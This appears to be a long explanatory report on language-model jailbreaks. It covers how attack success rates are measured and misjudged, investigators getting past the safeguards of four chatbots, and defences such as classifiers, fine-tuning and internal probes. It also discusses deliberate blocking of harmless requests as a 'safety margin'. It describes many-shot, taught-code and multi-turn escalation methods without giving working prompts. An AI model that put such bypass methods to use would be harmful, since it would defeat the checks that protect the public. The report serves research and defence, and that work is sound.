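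Resistance can also disappear between releases if a company changes its safety training or adds an ability that the training doesn't cover. Chang and colleagues' experiment suggests that pretraining a model again may also be enough to give it different weaknesses. The most effective jailbreak format stayed the same in 67% of comparisons when they repeated the safety training, but in only 27% when they repeated the pretraining on the same data. Even when one format beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed about a quarter of the time on a model from a new pretraining run.

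A company therefore can't assume that a new model is as resistant as the old one, even if both had the same data and safety training. Chang and colleagues recommend repeating adversarial testing for each new pretraining run. Cisco advises organisations to publish success rates by type of attack for every release, and to hold back deployments that do worse than the previous version against the most effective types.

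## What do published success rates say about real danger?

An attack success rate depends on which requests the researchers chose, how often they tried each one and what they counted as a success. There is no standard for any of these, so two sound studies of the same attack on the same model can report very different rates. Neither rate measures whether the answers would have helped anyone cause harm.

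### Requests and tries

The choice of requests can change the success rate more than the choice of attack does. In Cisco's 2026 test of 15 commercial models, attacks carried out over several turns of conversation succeeded in two of 54 attempts involving bomb threats (3.7%) and 46 of 75 involving murder (61.3%). A test set with nine bomb-threat requests for every murder request would give an average success rate of about 9%, and the opposite mix would give about 56%. The five main attack strategies differed much less, averaging between 20.0% and 29.9% across all the models.

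The number of tries matters because some studies report the share of tries that succeed, while others report the share of requests that succeed at least once. If each of ten independent tries at a request has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. But a 10% rate per try could also come from a test set in which one request in ten always works and the rest never do, and ten tries would then still succeed on only 10% of the requests. A study that publishes both rates lets readers distinguish a model that occasionally complies with any harmful request from one that always complies with a few. The rates that Huang, Li and Tang reported for taught codes count a request as a success if any try works, which is reasonable when attackers can retry freely, but less so for a product that bans accounts after repeated attempts.

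### The judge and the threshold

The simplest judge searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every other answer as a success. Souly and colleagues (2024) developed a stricter judge, StrongREJECT, which scores whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer is. They found that many claimed jailbreaks had produced poor answers.

In a later study, *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the judges. They applied 11 known jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests and sent the resulting 660 prompts to GPT-4o mini. (This is a different Huang from the co-author of the study of taught codes.) They discarded answers containing a stock refusal and labelled the remaining 330 by hand. An answer counted as a success only if the model had understood the request and given a complete, clear and relevant reply. Going by the published results, about 73 answers met this standard.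 The success rate across the 660 prompts was therefore 11% by the human labels, but would have been 50% by a search for refusal phrases.

Huang and colleagues then ran eight existing judges on the 330 answers. They reported each judge's precision, the share of its claimed successes that were real, and its recall, the share of real successes it found. These two figures imply the success rate each judge would have reported. The table shows that rate for four of the eight judges and for JailMeter, the researchers' own judge. Llama Guard is a safety classifier from Meta.

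| Judge | Success rate on the 330 answers | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 22% | – |
| JailbreakRadar | 92% | 29% |
| HarmBench | 34% | 80% |
| StrongREJECT | 8% | 81% |
| Keyword search and Llama Guard | 0% | 78% |
| JailMeter | 22% | 97% |

Depending on the judge, the same answers could therefore produce a reported success rate anywhere from zero to 92%. JailbreakRadar's judge tended to count any willing-sounding answer as a success, even if it lacked what the request asked for. StrongREJECT missed about three-quarters of the real successes. The judge built on Llama Guard found no successes, yet it agreed with the human labels 78% of the time because 78% of the answers were failures. Agreement alone is a poor guide to a judge's quality. The judges would differ less on an ordinary set of answers, which would include plain refusals that nearly any judge can recognise.

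When a judge gives scores, the success rate also depends on the threshold for counting an answer as a success. Suppose a judge rates 100 answers from 1 to 5 and gives ten of them a 5, fifteen a 4 and fifteen a 3. The success rate is 10% if only a 5 counts, 25% if a 4 is enough and 40% if a 3 is. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret if the paper doesn't state its threshold.

JailMeter tries to avoid being misled by the extra text that jailbreaks often produce, such as disclaimers, role-play and repetition. One model splits the answer into short units of meaning, and a second picks out the units that bear on the original request. Two more then score the selection for relevance, s_rel, and conciseness, s_con, and the software combines the scores:

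quality = s_rel − β(1 − s_con)

The constant β sets the penalty for irrelevant text. The second model revises its selection until the quality stops improving or the process reaches a fixed limit. A final model then judges whether the selected text fulfils the request. Agreement with the human labels was 88% with the final model alone, 91% with one round of selection, and 97% with the full process.

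These figures make JailMeter look somewhat better than it is, because the same team set the standard, labelled the answers and designed a judge to apply that standard. The standard is also debatable, because an answer that leaves out one step counts as a failure even though it could still help someone who already knows that step.

The researchers also used a smaller version of JailMeter to retest the 11 jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models. Several of the jailbreaks did much worse than their inventors had reported. These methods typically reword a request many times or break it into parts, which can change its meaning. When it does, the model answers a question that is no longer the harmful one, and a lenient judge counts the answer as a success.

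Judging errors matter most when real successes are rare. If r is the true success rate, t the judge's recall and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

reported rate = t·r + f·(1 − r)

If the true success rate is 0.5%, a judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly accepts 2% of failures will give a measured rate of about 2.4%, and about four in five of the successes it records will be false. For a well-defended model, people need to read the apparent successes before drawing conclusions from the rate. When Chang and colleagues checked a sample by hand, the average compliance rate in their study fell by almost half.

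### What a zero can hide

A test that records no successes doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Suppose an attack fails 175 times out of 175. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁷⁵. The usual 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so the highest plausible value of p is the one that makes this chance 2.5%:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/175) ≈ 2.1%

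Allowing the full 5% error on one side lowers the upper limit to 1.7%, close to the result of the common shortcut of dividing three by the number of attempts. Either way, 175 failures are compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts at that rate would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Many reports use a simpler formula, in which p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of attempts:

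margin of error = 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

When the observed success rate, p̂, is zero, the margin of error is also zero, which would imply complete certainty after a single failed attempt. Cisco uses this kind of approximation and warns that it may understate the uncertainty, especially in small samples. Most of Cisco's comparisons of one model on one category of content used only five attacks, and no successes in five is compatible with a true success rate of up to 52%.

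Repeating a request also provides less information than trying a different one. Suppose the 175 attempts were 35 requests tried five times each, and that each request either always worked or never did. The sample would then contain only 35 independent results, and the upper limit would rise from 2.1% to 10%. Real models fall somewhere in between, since sampling is partly random but some requests are much easier to unblock than others. These calculations apply only to the attack and requests that the researchers tried, not to a better attack.

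### Are jailbroken answers any good?

A judge can rate an answer complete and relevant when it is wrong. Testing whether harmful instructions work would mean carrying them out, so *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić and colleagues, 2025) uses harmless questions. According to Huang and colleagues, the method trains models to refuse questions in subjects such as biology and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and then tests whether a jailbreak recovers the correct answers. The "tax" is the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken.

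Huang and colleagues object that these subjects may not represent real malicious requests. Unlike a mathematics problem, which usually has one right answer, a plan may have several workable versions, or fail at a practical step that no exam covers. Still, the method measures correctness, which most judges of harmful answers can only guess from how convincing the text sounds.

Small losses of accuracy can greatly reduce the chance that a long procedure is correct. In another invented example, if each of ten steps is correct 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole procedure is correct only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it is correct 90% of the time. A user with expert knowledge can spot and correct a bad step, but novices, who would gain most from a jailbroken model, often can't.

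More capable models generally lost less answer quality in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, so newer models probably offer less of this kind of protection. Results from 2024 showing that jailbroken answers were poor therefore give little reassurance about the models on sale now. The loss probably also depends on the type of in-context jailbreak. A taught code makes the model translate as well as answer, which reduced accuracy in Huang, Li and Tang's tests, whereas repeated demonstrations in ordinary language require no translation.

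### Cisco's test of 15 models

Press coverage in July 2026 linked Cisco's success rates to biological weapons. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* cited a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers had gradually steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini into giving information about such weapons within five turns. The Next Web also gave success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models. Cisco's report of 27 May contains the same range for 15 models from the same five companies, but for a broad mix of harmful content. The 88% is therefore very unlikely to be the rate at which any model helped with biological weapons.

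A single published success rate for a named model can mislead, even when researchers have measured it carefully. In its May test, Cisco sent each model the same 2,006 single prompts, and made 6,986 attacks across all the models in conversations where the attacker could adapt to each reply. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% in conversations. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the models. One model's rate was 55 points higher in conversations, while another's was 35 points lower. For one model, turning on reasoning mode cut the rate in conversations from 88% to 43%.

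Many of Cisco's successes also had little to do with serious danger. Single prompts succeeded most often at eliciting hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. In conversations, Cisco counted extracting a model's system prompt as a success, and 41% of attempts to do so worked. Anthropic does not consider this a cybersecurity risk and publishes its own system prompts.

Cisco acknowledges further limits. Its researchers tested the models through programming interfaces, without the filters and system prompts of a finished product. They chose some prompts because they were hard to resist, so the rates don't show how often ordinary use leads to harm. They also reused the success labels from an earlier stage of their work instead of judging the answers again for the report. Cisco calls the result a rate under its own labelling rules, not an absolute measure of harm.

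The methods Cisco names include role-play, paraphrase, impersonation and gradual escalation, but no attacks based on repeated demonstrations or a taught code. A model's earlier answers may have served as examples later in a conversation, but the test did not isolate that effect, so its success rates do not measure in-context jailbreaks.

### The GAO's covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, took nearly the opposite approach. Its investigators covertly tested finished products and checked whether the resulting attack plans would work. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, they tested four of the most used platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in spring 2026. They gave two platforms a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two a scenario about an attack on the electrical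 grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) adds that GAO assigned the scenarios at random.

All four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Their safeguards reacted in every case, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them. GAO then verified the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. These checks provide much better evidence about the quality of the answers than an automated judge can, although an expert's opinion that a plan is feasible doesn't prove that it would succeed.

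The investigators could keep trying, so the time they needed is more informative than their four successes out of four, which are not a success rate in the usual sense. The UK AI Security Institute also records how long its experts take to find a jailbreak, which accounts for persistence, unlike a success rate per prompt. But GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and one scenario on each of four platforms is too little to compare them.

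GAO also says that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. If that is right, a judge that checks answers only for secret or forbidden facts would miss the main danger. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same task to a second group with ordinary search tools and comparing the time taken and the quality of the plans.

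GAO attributes its success to "common safeguard-bypassing techniques" but does not name them in its summary, so it is unclear whether the investigators used in-context jailbreaks. Their result is good evidence that determined people could get past the safeguards on four major products in early 2026, but not that in-context jailbreaks were the reason.

### A scale for severity

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates a jailbreak by the danger it creates instead of by how often it works. Anthropic developed the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to secure software, and released it when Claude Fable 5 returned to general use. The scale covers only cybersecurity. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious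 than the one below it.

The level depends on scores for four qualities:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. Output that an expert must sort through to find the useful parts scores lower.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or tasks on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
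- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept secret gets zero.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find the flaw, when no other tool could, the gain would have been large. If someone jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell today, the gain is zero, because every scanner detects it. A capability gain of zero ends the scoring, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. An ordinary success rate would count both jailbreaks equally, because the model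 does the same thing in each case.

The general idea behind in-context jailbreaks, repeated demonstrations, has been public for years, which suggests a high discoverability score, though a particular working prompt may still be secret. A jailbreak that works reliably on a weak model may still rate CJS-0 because it gives an attacker nothing new, while one that rarely succeeds could be serious on a model that can find flaws no other tool can. The rating can therefore rise as models improve, even if the technique stays the same and its success rate falls.

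Adding the four scores together can give very different jailbreaks the same total. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and zero for everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four, though most people would worry more about the first. Anthropic partly deals with this by letting assessors raise the level set by the total, but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, when a single output is dangerous enough to need a response on its own, or when a jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other known flaws.

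Assessors can also raise a jailbreak's level if it has no near-term remedy because it "exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". In-context learning looks like the clearest example, because developers can't simply remove it. Read broadly, the provision would let assessors raise the level of almost every in-context jailbreak.

A narrower reading makes more sense because the provision is about whether a remedy is available. The resistant configurations in Adversa AI's tests suggest that a company may be able to stop a particular technique without changing how the model learns from its prompt. A higher level is justified if new versions keep getting through after each fix, but would exaggerate the danger if a classifier can soon block the technique. Assessors would therefore need to test variations on the reported prompt before deciding, because blocking the original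 prompt doesn't show that a fix will last.

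## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A company can change the prompt before the model reads it, retrain the model, or run other software alongside it. Each option has a drawback, usually extra computing or refusals of harmless requests. The evidence is strongest for safety classifiers, though their developers don't claim they stop every jailbreak.

### Adding text to the prompt

The defence that takes the fewest resources is a warning, which Anthropic's researchers placed before and after the user's text in their 2024 many-shot study. According to Maginative's *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows*, they warned Claude 2.0 that the coming question might trick it into an answer that violated its principles. Anthropic reported that this kind of change cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case.

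If a model treats the examples in a prompt as evidence of how the assistant behaves, a warning could help by weakening that evidence, because a dialogue that looks like a trick reveals little about the assistant's normal behaviour. This explanation is a conjecture, and the 2% figure describes one attack on one old model. Anthropic also said it was still studying how such changes affected the model's usefulness. A standing warning might, for instance, lead a model to mistake a long list of examples pasted in for an honest reason for an attack.

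Chen and colleagues propose SafeEnd, which puts a single fixed example of safe behaviour, rather than a warning, into the prompt. It requires no training or access to the model's weights, so a business that only rents a model could use it. They argue that earlier prompt-level defences often rely on rough filters or patches and may weaken as the attack gets longer.

One demonstration of refusal could offset most of the effect of hundreds of compliant examples if later examples count for less, as Bigelow and colleagues found. Suppose a refusal is a thousand times less likely from a compliant assistant than from a cautious one. In the toy calculation with Bayes' rule, that refusal would cancel about ten examples that each double the odds, which is a small share of 200 if all examples count equally. With a discount of 0.5, the value used earlier for illustration, the 200 examples carry only as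 much weight as 14 undiscounted ones, and the refusal would offset most of that.

### Training the model to resist

Anthropic's further training in 2024 increased the number of examples the attack needed but didn't change how fast the model learned from them. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) did better by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 items. Some were attack prompts followed by a refusal or, where the examples showed an assistant insulting people, a polite answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, which they included to preserve the model's ability to learn from a prompt.

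They combined this with input sanitisation. Chat software uses special markers to show the model where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Sanitisation removes those markers from anything the user types, so that an invented dialogue looks less like a real one. The training data included attack prompts that had been sanitised this way.

The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, found the model's answers appropriate under the longest attacks that reliably fit. These attacks contained 48 examples in most tests and 28 in one.

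| Test set | No defence | Cleaned prompt | Fine-tuned model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Cleaning the prompt was almost enough to defend against the harmful requests but did little against the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because this small model couldn't understand the altered text. If so, it would help less with a larger model.

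After fine-tuning, adding examples no longer made harmful answers more probable on three of the four sets. On the first set, their probability still rose, but more slowly. Extrapolating that curve, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work at roughly 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Llama's window in these tests was 8,192 tokens, so the short window provided part of the protection. A commercial model with a million-token window would need training on much longer attacks, and this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

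In the one direct test of ordinary in-context learning, the fine-tuned model did as well as the original. Each model saw up to 64 strings of ones and zeros, each paired with a string of the words "even" and "odd", and had to work out the rule without instructions. Their scores on a standard test of conversation were also close, at 7.73 and 7.85 out of 10, and the fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. Fine-tuning did some damage to style. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared pairs of replies from long everyday conversations and preferred the original model's 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%.

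The string puzzle is a narrow test and fairly similar to the puzzles in the training data. A harder test would be to give the model 50 labelled abusive messages, as a content moderator might, and ask it to label the next one. The moderator needs the model to learn from the offensive examples without imitating them, and a model that had learned to disregard such examples might label messages less accurately.

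### Why not shorten the context window?

Anthropic calls limiting the context window the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, but rejected it because users would lose the benefits of long inputs. In 2023, ten examples were often enough to jailbreak GPT-4, and ten can fit in a window as small as GPT-3's. A window too short to hold them would also be too short for most contracts, a modest computer program, or the earlier part of any long conversation. It would still not stop a jailbreak that teaches the model a code in a few paragraphs.

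Weakening in-context learning in general would be worse, because ordinary tasks such as following a house style depend on it. Developers therefore try to make the model ignore particular lessons from the prompt, as Ackerman and Panickssery did, or let it learn and then check its output.

### How a safety classifier works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the second kind, which Anthropic built to block help with making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It targeted universal jailbreaks, because a novice would need detailed and reliable answers to many questions in a row to make one of these weapons.

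Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the classifier should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and what it should block, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes many requests and answers of both kinds. Software translates them, rewords them and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. Anthropic fine-tunes smaller language models on this material. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and produce new data without waiting for real attacks.

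In the finished product, an input classifier checks the prompt before the main model answers. Its training covers prompts that try to set up a coded way of communicating, which makes it directly relevant to taught codes. An output classifier then follows the answer as the model writes it. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful:

pₜ = P(whole answer is harmful | first t tokens)

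If pₜ rises above a set threshold, the software stops the answer there. Users who make harmless requests see text appear at the normal speed, because the classifier runs while the answer is being generated.

Sharma and colleagues say that the output classifier reduces the threat from many-shot jailbreaking. This is probably because the classifier processes only the main model's answer, so it isn't exposed to the two hundred examples in the prompt that may have led the main model to answer everything.

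### The 2025 results

Anthropic tested a prototype defence by offering outsiders up to $15,000 to break it. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get ten forbidden questions answered with one technique. No one managed all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be a usable product.

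Researchers tested an improved version of the classifiers, built to block information about chemical weapons, on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

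In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak it. The system held for five days, but by the end of the week four people had answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their techniques to be a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, Anthropic could have investigated anyone who repeatedly triggered them.

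A difference of 0.38 points matters because very few requests are attacks. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is a serious attempt to get weapons information. A million requests would then include ten such attempts. A classifier that wrongly refuses 0.38% of harmless requests would block about 3,800 of them, so nearly everyone it blocked would be innocent. The attack rate is invented, but false refusals would be the classifier's main drawback at any realistic rate, which is why Anthropic put so much work into reducing them.

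### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing showed that judging the prompt and the answer separately missed some harm that was plain when the two were read together. Anthropic's new "exchange classifier" therefore assesses each part of an answer in light of the prompt. This raised the cost of the safeguards by half, because a larger model had to check the answers.

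To bring the cost down, the researchers arranged the checks in two stages. A cheap check covers everything and passes anything suspicious to a better and more expensive one. The cheap check can afford to be jumpy, since a false alarm leads to a second look instead of a refusal. If the cheap check costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive one c₂, and the first passes on a share q of the traffic, then

cost per exchange = c₁ + q·c₂

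In the first two-stage version, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. With c₂ = 1, the total cost was about 0.43. The first stage accounted for more than three-quarters of that, so the obvious way to save was to make it cheaper.

The researchers built the first stage from numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. A "linear probe" multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned in training and adds them up to get a score for harmfulness. That takes a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic passed on, the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. When an exchange reaches the second stage, the software combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

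The table compares the designs. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single technique got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Cost of safeguards, older system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
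| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at about 1% of the cost of running the model. The gain in robustness is less certain than the table suggests. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but they would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. All three newer designs had lower rates than the old one, which makes a real improvement more likely, but the vulnerability counts are small.

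The size of the drop in false refusals also depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the version of the older system in the table, which had a rate of 0.073%, the drop is about a third. A rate of 0.05% is low enough that most people would rarely notice it. But these classifiers look for a narrow range of weapons information, and a product that blocks a broader subject may have to refuse much more.

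### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest example. Its underlying model is better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic released it with classifiers that let through only requests that look very clearly safe, blocking many that the company believes are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it is much larger than in any earlier launch.

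A simple calculation shows why a company might do this. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, L the damage from answering a harmful request and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when the expected damage exceeds the expected inconvenience:

p·L > (1 − p)·B, or p > B / (B + L)

If the company thinks a harmful answer would be 10,000 times worse than an unnecessary block, it should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful, even one that is 99.9% likely to be innocent. A more capable model increases L, the harm from a bad answer, which justifies blocking at even lower probabilities. But the calculation is only as reliable as the company's guess at L, and the customers whose innocent requests are blocked have no say in it.

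Anthropic also reduced B by having a less capable model answer when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. At launch the fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it took over certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation. In its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

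Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to always block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They are also meant to block "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing, where companies hire people to try to break into their systems. The text of a request doesn't prove who sent it or whether they have permission, so penetration testers lose access until Anthropic has a better way to identify them. Low-risk work, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find, is mostly legitimate. Anthropic would like to allow much of it but still blocks a large share. Ordinary debugging is meant to be allowed but is sometimes blocked.

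The margin gives some protection even when a jailbreak works. A technique that barely gets past the classifier often unlocks only requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless. Anthropic puts all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 in this minor category. This is the company's assessment of its own product, though it says testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agree that the safeguards are extremely strong.

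Each new fix can cause more harmless requests to be flagged. Before Fable 5 returned from its suspension in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique. The classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

The defences restricted biology users most. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* illustrated the filters' strictness with the question "What is protein?" In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. This mostly helped clinicians and people with everyday questions about health or schoolwork. Questions on virology, toxicology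 and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Most of those early blocks came from a classifier that couldn't yet tell the cases apart, and Anthropic removed them with weeks of work. It argues that it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it did that work. This is a fair argument for blocking too much temporarily. The remaining blocks are harder to remove through better training, because growing a dangerous pathogen can be a step towards either a vaccine or a weapon.

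### Reading the model's internal activity

Anthropic's production probe detects jailbreaks from a model's internal activations. Other researchers are taking the idea further by trying to interrupt jailbreaks within those activations.

Kadali and Papalexakis trained simple classifiers to find the layers of a model where jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts differed most, then skipped those layers when a prompt looked like a jailbreak. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been altered to remove its refusals, so any protection had to come from their method. It blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts but changed the model's behaviour on 6% of harmless prompts. That rate would be too high for a commercial product; Anthropic's system refuses one request in 2,000.

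Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, watch how widely the model spreads its attention over the earlier text. For each word it writes, a model gives every earlier position i a share of attention pᵢ. Over K positions, the spread is

H = −(1/log K) · Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is 0 if all the attention goes to one position and 1 if it is perfectly even. The software measures H while the model reads the prompt and again as it writes. If attention stays more diffuse than it was during reading, the software damps the changes that one layer makes to the model's internal state, and the longer this lasts, the stronger the damping. Using each prompt as its own baseline matters because some harmless prompts produce diffuse attention too.

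The method stopped an average of 97.0% and 98.4% of attempts using seven known attacks on two of the three main models tested. Dang and colleagues also report that the models refused fewer harmless requests with this method than with the seven other defences they tested. These are good results for a method that requires no training, but the models were small open ones. Only whoever runs a model can use the method, because it works on the model's internal state.

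### Testing against attackers who adapt

Most figures for warnings, fine-tuning and internal signals come from tests against attacks that existed before the defence. Real attackers see what fails and try something else. A defence can score perfectly on a fixed list of old prompts because its developers designed it around that list.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each one. The defences ranged from added prompt text to special training. In their original evaluations, most had attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and none of the 12 proved robust. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't merely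 fooled an automated judge.

Given this, a low attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts should count for little. The 4.4% rate for Anthropic's first classifiers comes from such a set, although some of its 10,000 prompts targeted classifiers specifically. The public demonstration was a better test, and participants found a universal jailbreak.

But Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break. For a company deciding what to release, it matters whether a jailbreak takes an afternoon or a year of work.

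Developers usually raise that effort by layering safeguards. If an attack has a 10% chance of getting past each of three safeguards, and their failures are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. If all three fail on the same attacks, the chance is still 10%, and the second and third add expense but no protection. Safeguards that work differently should therefore help more than copies of one another. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence for this. The mistakes of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, and pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks.

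Monitoring also makes a long search for a jailbreak harder. The testers of Anthropic's latest system made 198,000 attempts between them. Someone who made that many on a live account would set off the classifiers repeatedly, and the company could close the account long before the search succeeded.

### How much effort a universal jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute has the longest public record of measurements from outside the companies. In his December 2025 talk, Davies said its testers had broken every system they tried, but the time they needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) puts the increase at roughly 40-fold. This is a large gain, but a government or a well-funded criminal group can still easily afford seven hours of an expert's time.

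Jailbreaks took longer to find in Anthropic's tests, perhaps because its bounty hunters were less specialised. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in the older classifier system, and estimated that each took an average of 27 hours. They found one in the exchange classifier after 100 hours, and none in the final system after about 1,700 hours of combined effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. A system can therefore seem safer than it is when bounty hunters find nothing.

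Automation may also make hours of human work a less useful measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The cost of an automated attack depends partly on the price of computing and on how many attempts a company tolerates.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have had to spend in July to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two resisted, and the other two could each be jailbroken for less than $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that developers already use in their products. If those defences explain the difference between the models, the weaker products could catch up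 without new research.

None of these defences carries over fully to models whose weights anyone can download. Davies reports that such models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Classifiers and account monitoring run on the company's servers, so they don't come with the weights. Resistance trained into the model does come with them, but further fine-tuning can remove it, as Ackerman and Panickssery point out.

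## Should jailbreak findings be published?

A researcher who finds a jailbreak can publish the exact prompt, describe the method without the prompt, release only success rates, or tell only the companies. These options differ in how much they help defenders and attackers, so people who agree that the public should hear about a finding can still disagree about how much to release. In-context jailbreaks make the decision harder because one sentence can convey the general idea and developers can't remove the ability these jailbreaks exploit.

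### The case for publishing

Publishing jailbreak findings lets developers defend against attacks they might not otherwise know about. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which describes a public benchmark called JailbreakBench, calls fine-tuning on known jailbreak prompts a promising way to make models more robust. It also says the code for most attacks is already public, so malicious users have it whether or not defenders do.

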